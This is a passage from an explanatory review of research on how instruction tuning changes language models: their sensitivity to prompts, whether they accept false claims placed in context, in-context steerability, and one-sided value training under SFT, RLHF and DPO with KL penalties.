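Hewitt and colleagues also tested how much of the link between instruction and answer comes from tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B on 1,030 answers with the instructions deleted, so the training data didn't link answers to requests. The resulting model still won 43.3% of comparisons with the normally tuned version, where 50% would mean equal quality. OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining, won 43.7% in the same test. Some answers begin by restating the request,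 which could have revealed the instructions, but removing nearly all such openings made no difference.

The base models could already match answers to instructions. Llama-2-7B gave an instruction's own answer a higher probability than an answer to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. This is an easy test, because shared vocabulary would often be enough to pass it. Still, it explains how training on answers alone can work. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each text y by a factor w(y) that is large for anything that reads like a helpful answer and doesn't depend on the prompt x. The odds between two answers become

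p(y₁|x)/p(y₂|x) · w(y₁)/w(y₂)

If both continuations read like helpful answers, the two factors are about equal and cancel, so the tuned model ranks them as the base model did. But continuations like "Give me a recipe for cake" no longer take probability away from either one.

A change that ignores the prompt can therefore make a model respond to the prompt more. Hewitt and colleagues showed this by leaving Llama-2-7B's weights alone and adjusting its output probabilities with three handwritten rules. One slowly raises the chance of ending the answer, another penalises repetition, and the third changes the probabilities of 15 word fragments by fixed amounts. None of the rules depends on the instruction's content, but together they raised the win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. The fixed bonus for caveats described earlier had the opposite effect. A uniform change can reveal or hide a model's sensitivity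 to the prompt, depending on what was limiting that sensitivity before.

Training on one narrow task also taught models to follow instructions to some degree. Models tuned only to write poems won 22.9% of comparisons, and those tuned only on school maths won 23.7%. They wrote poems or maths solutions when the request resembled their training data and gave ordinary answers otherwise. But models tuned only on chess won just 2.1%, no better than the base model.

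These experiments are from 2024, and the models are small by current standards. Ordinary instruction tuning still had a real advantage, but the results suggest that it mostly brings out a link the models had already formed during pretraining.

### When the prompt contradicts what the model knows

Following a prompt can also mean accepting false statements in it. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, gave three base models and their tuned versions false statements about facts the models had learned, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Each statement was either a single sentence or a short passage with supporting detail, such as a description of Messi's career in the NBA. The table shows how often each model then gave the false answer.

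| Model | Bare sentence: base → tuned | Detailed passage: base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 26% | 98% → 95% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 65% → 22% | 100% → 88% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87% → 37% | 100% → 99% |

The tuned models were much more sensitive to how the statement was presented. In Llama, the gap in acceptance between the two versions grew from 31 percentage points to 69. Much of that growth is a ceiling effect. Tuning mainly pushed the model towards its own memory with both versions, but this lowered acceptance less for the detailed passages, because the base models already accepted nearly all of them. Measured in log-odds, the gap grew only from about 3.3 to 4.1.

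It is also unclear whether the extra sensitivity is an improvement. The tuned models still accepted false claims when they came in detailed passages instead of bare sentences. Every statement in the test was false, and rejecting it counted as success, so a model that rejected bare statements in general would look just as sceptical. That model would also reject a user's correct statement that a company had moved its headquarters.

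Tuning seems to have preserved the mechanism that determines whether a model relies on its prompt or its memory. This mechanism is a small set of attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another. The most important heads were largely the same before and after tuning, with an overlap of 0.60 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 means identical sets, but tuning changed how much weight each one got.

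The training data is a likely reason for the shift. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), when a model already knows the answers to many training questions, training makes it rely more on memory. This fits a finding by Goyal and colleagues, cited in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), that during instruction tuning models at first relied more on a context that contradicted their memory, and later relied on it less. Both effects arise in supervised training, without any preference data.

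### Drawing out an ability or overriding a habit

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of examples in a prompt. The first, capability elicitation, is to show the model which of its existing abilities to use. For instance, three sentences with their French translations show that the task is translation, and any competent translator would then give much the same answer. The second, in-context steerability, is to give the model information it couldn't have known, such as three of a person's answers to an opinion survey, so that it has to move away from what it would otherwise predict.

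To measure it, they collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In some, the model predicts a person's judgements from their earlier ones, and in others it continues a series of numbers drawn from an unknown distribution. They compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. A chat model might do badly just because the prompt layout is unfamiliar, so they tried three formats for each tuned model and kept the best result.

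Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what the tuned models had trained for. On general capability tasks the pattern reversed, with accuracy rising in 8 of 24 comparisons and falling in 2. (Even that advantage depends on the set-up. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that base models beat tuned ones on school maths without worked examples, though they sampled the two groups by different methods.)

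Tuning often reduced accuracy only slightly. Gemma's accuracy at predicting an individual's answers to the World Values Survey fell from 42.1% to 40.4%, but the probability it gave to the person's actual answer fell much further, from a typical 22% to under 2%. The tuned model was nearly as accurate as before but far more overconfident, which is the miscalibration discussed earlier in another setting.

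Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may leave a model with expectations too strong for a few examples to overturn, which could look like insensitivity. Suppose a model is choosing between answers A and B, and each example in the prompt makes B three times as likely relative to A. If the model starts with 80% on A, the odds are 4 to 1 and two examples are enough to change its answer. If it starts with 99.9%, the odds are 999 to 1 and it takes seven. Each example shifts the odds by the same factor in both cases, but after three examples the second model still favors A.

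This account is untested, and Sorensen and colleagues offer other explanations, including too much training on tasks with a single right answer. They compared base models only with finished ones, so they can't say which training stage is responsible.

Spectrum Tuning also showed that further training needn't have this effect. Its method, which has the same name, starts from the base model and uses ordinary supervised training. Each training sequence contains a description of a task and many outputs from it in random order, and the model learns to predict each output from the description and the earlier outputs. For the first output it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all plausible outputs. For later ones, it does better by adjusting to the outputs it has already seen. In 15 multiple-choice comparisons on new tasks, the tuned model's accuracy matched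 the base model's in ten, was higher in three and was lower in two.

### Training a model on one side of an argument

Dierking and colleagues varied the training themselves to test whether a model trained towards one view can still take the opposite one when told to. Their 2,953 questions come from CDEval, a benchmark based on six cultural dimensions proposed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Each question describes an everyday decision and offers two reasonable actions. For example, one question is whether to plan a trip in detail or keep the itinerary flexible, which reflects the dimension of how comfortable a person is with uncertainty. Another dimension contrasts individual choice with duty to the group.

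For each dimension they trained one copy of a model towards each side, which makes twelve runs. They used SFT on Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama-3.1, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. They held back 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work or family, and measured three things:

- the model's default, meaning the action it picks when the prompt takes no side;
- its steerability, meaning whether it picks the matching action when told to favour one side, and also when told to favour the other;
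- its recognition, meaning whether it can identify which action expresses each side.

The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1 under SFT. The last column shows the results after the team trained the one-sided models further on recognition questions only. The default starts at 50% because the twelve runs come in opposite pairs.

| Share of held-out questions | Start | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
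|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the actions for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

After three passes through the training data, the model chose the trained action almost regardless of its instructions. The effect was just as strong on work and family, which the training did not cover, so the model had learned to favour a value and not just particular answers. Training on recognition questions then made the model steerable again and left its new default mostly in place.

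Dierking and colleagues interpret the fall in recognition as a sign that the model can no longer identify which action fits the other side. The score of 11% also suggests that the model tends to name the trained action regardless of the side. Random guessing would get both halves of a question right 25% of the time, and always naming the trained action would score zero. The tendency to name the trained action could easily carry over from training, because the recognition questions show the same pairs of actions.

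Answers in the model's own words support this reading. A language model rated them on a scale from 1 for one side to 7 for the other. When Llama was told to favour opposite sides, its answers were 4.6 points apart on average before training and 3.7 points apart afterwards, a drop of about a fifth. By then, it almost never obeyed an instruction to pick the opposite action from a list, but it could evidently still argue for the view it rarely picked.

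The link between recognition and steerability also weakens on other data. The team repeated the experiment with political questions from Pew surveys, training models towards the majority view of very liberal Democrats or of very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training again raised both, to 64% or more. The recognition training prompts are worded much like the steering prompts, and Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that some of the recovery may just be transfer between similar tasks.

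### What the penalty protects

The DPO runs show most clearly that a model can have a one-sided default and still take the other side on request, if training keeps it from drifting too far from the starting model. GPT-4.1 mini came to favour the trained side almost completely at every setting. With a KL weight of 0.05, steerability and recognition both fell below 25%. With a weight of 2, which is far heavier than usual, both stayed above 80%.

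The results for RLHF were less clear. With a KL penalty weight of 0.2, the trained models chose the trained side on 52% of questions, and with weights of 0.02 or less they usually chose it on more than 90%. Steerability on multiple-choice questions declined at every weight, and faster at lower weights. In free text the order reversed, and the models with a weight of 0.1 were among the hardest to steer. Those models had mostly kept the starting model's default, but they put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters combined. Some of the steerability lost under RLHF may therefore come from general damage to the model and have little to do with learning one point of view.

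Disagreement among raters did little to stop the model from giving the trained answer. When the team reversed a quarter of the preference labels, the strongest RLHF setting still produced that answer 93% of the time, compared with 92% for unanimous labels. The reward model had learned the majority's view and applied it to nearly every question, which is the amplification of majority preferences described earlier, now measured in a trained model. The figure dropped to 70% only when the team reversed 45% of the labels.

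Dierking and colleagues also propose adding a second penalty to RLHF to pull the mix of views a model expresses towards one chosen by the developer. In theory, the resulting mix falls between that target and what plain RLHF would produce. If plain RLHF would make the model express one view 99% of the time, the target is an even split, and the penalties have equal weight, the model would express that view about 91% of the time. In two small trials, the method moved the mix towards its target, but the team didn't test whether the models were also easier to steer.

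All of this training was deliberately one-sided. Dierking and colleagues trained each model on a single value with multiple-choice questions, using one run per setting, and they say they don't mean to describe deployed models, whose training mixes many goals. But one of their starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, had already been through all of OpenAI's post-training, and it was highly steerable towards either side at the start of the experiment. Ordinary post-training evidently doesn't have to stop a model from adopting a view that the prompt spells out.

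### Requests, hints and trained defaults

These results are compatible if tuning both makes the model give more weight to explicit requests and strengthens its defaults. In the invented example below, a user wants an unusual style. The log-odds that the model writes in that style are its default log-odds plus the effect of whatever the prompt contains.

| What the prompt contains | Base model | Tuned model |
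|---|---|---|
| Nothing about style | −1, or 27% | −5, or 0.7% |
| Three examples of the style | −1 + 3 = 2, or 88% | −5 + 3 = −2, or 12% |
| An explicit request for the style | −1 + 2 = 1, or 73% | −5 + 8 = 3, or 95% |

The tuned model does better than the base model when the user says what they want and worse when it has to infer it, even though both draw equally on the examples. Several other behaviours fit this pattern. Finished models obey checkable constraints, and some write dialect or add hedges when told to, but they do little of either by default. Tuned Llama's habit of finishing unrhymed poems in rhyme is another case of a model doing worse when it has to infer what the user wants.

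Models don't always follow explicit requests. GPT-4 kept rhyming its imitations of Whitman after users objected, and the one-sided models ignored direct instructions to choose the other action. In both cases, the request conflicted with something the model had been heavily trained to do. Dierking and colleagues' multiple-choice results can't show whether the default had become strong enough to override the instruction or the instruction had lost some of its influence, since either would produce the same choice.

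Hints matter in practice because people seldom specify everything. Dierking and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions being vegan. An assistant that suggests meat dishes by default should then stop without being told. Training may give models too little practice at this. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three instruction datasets depend on text supplied by the user. It argues that models learn from such data to pay less attention to what the user has written. Marking the examples that do depend on the user's text, so that the model could learn to treat them differently, improved performance on tasks of that kind.
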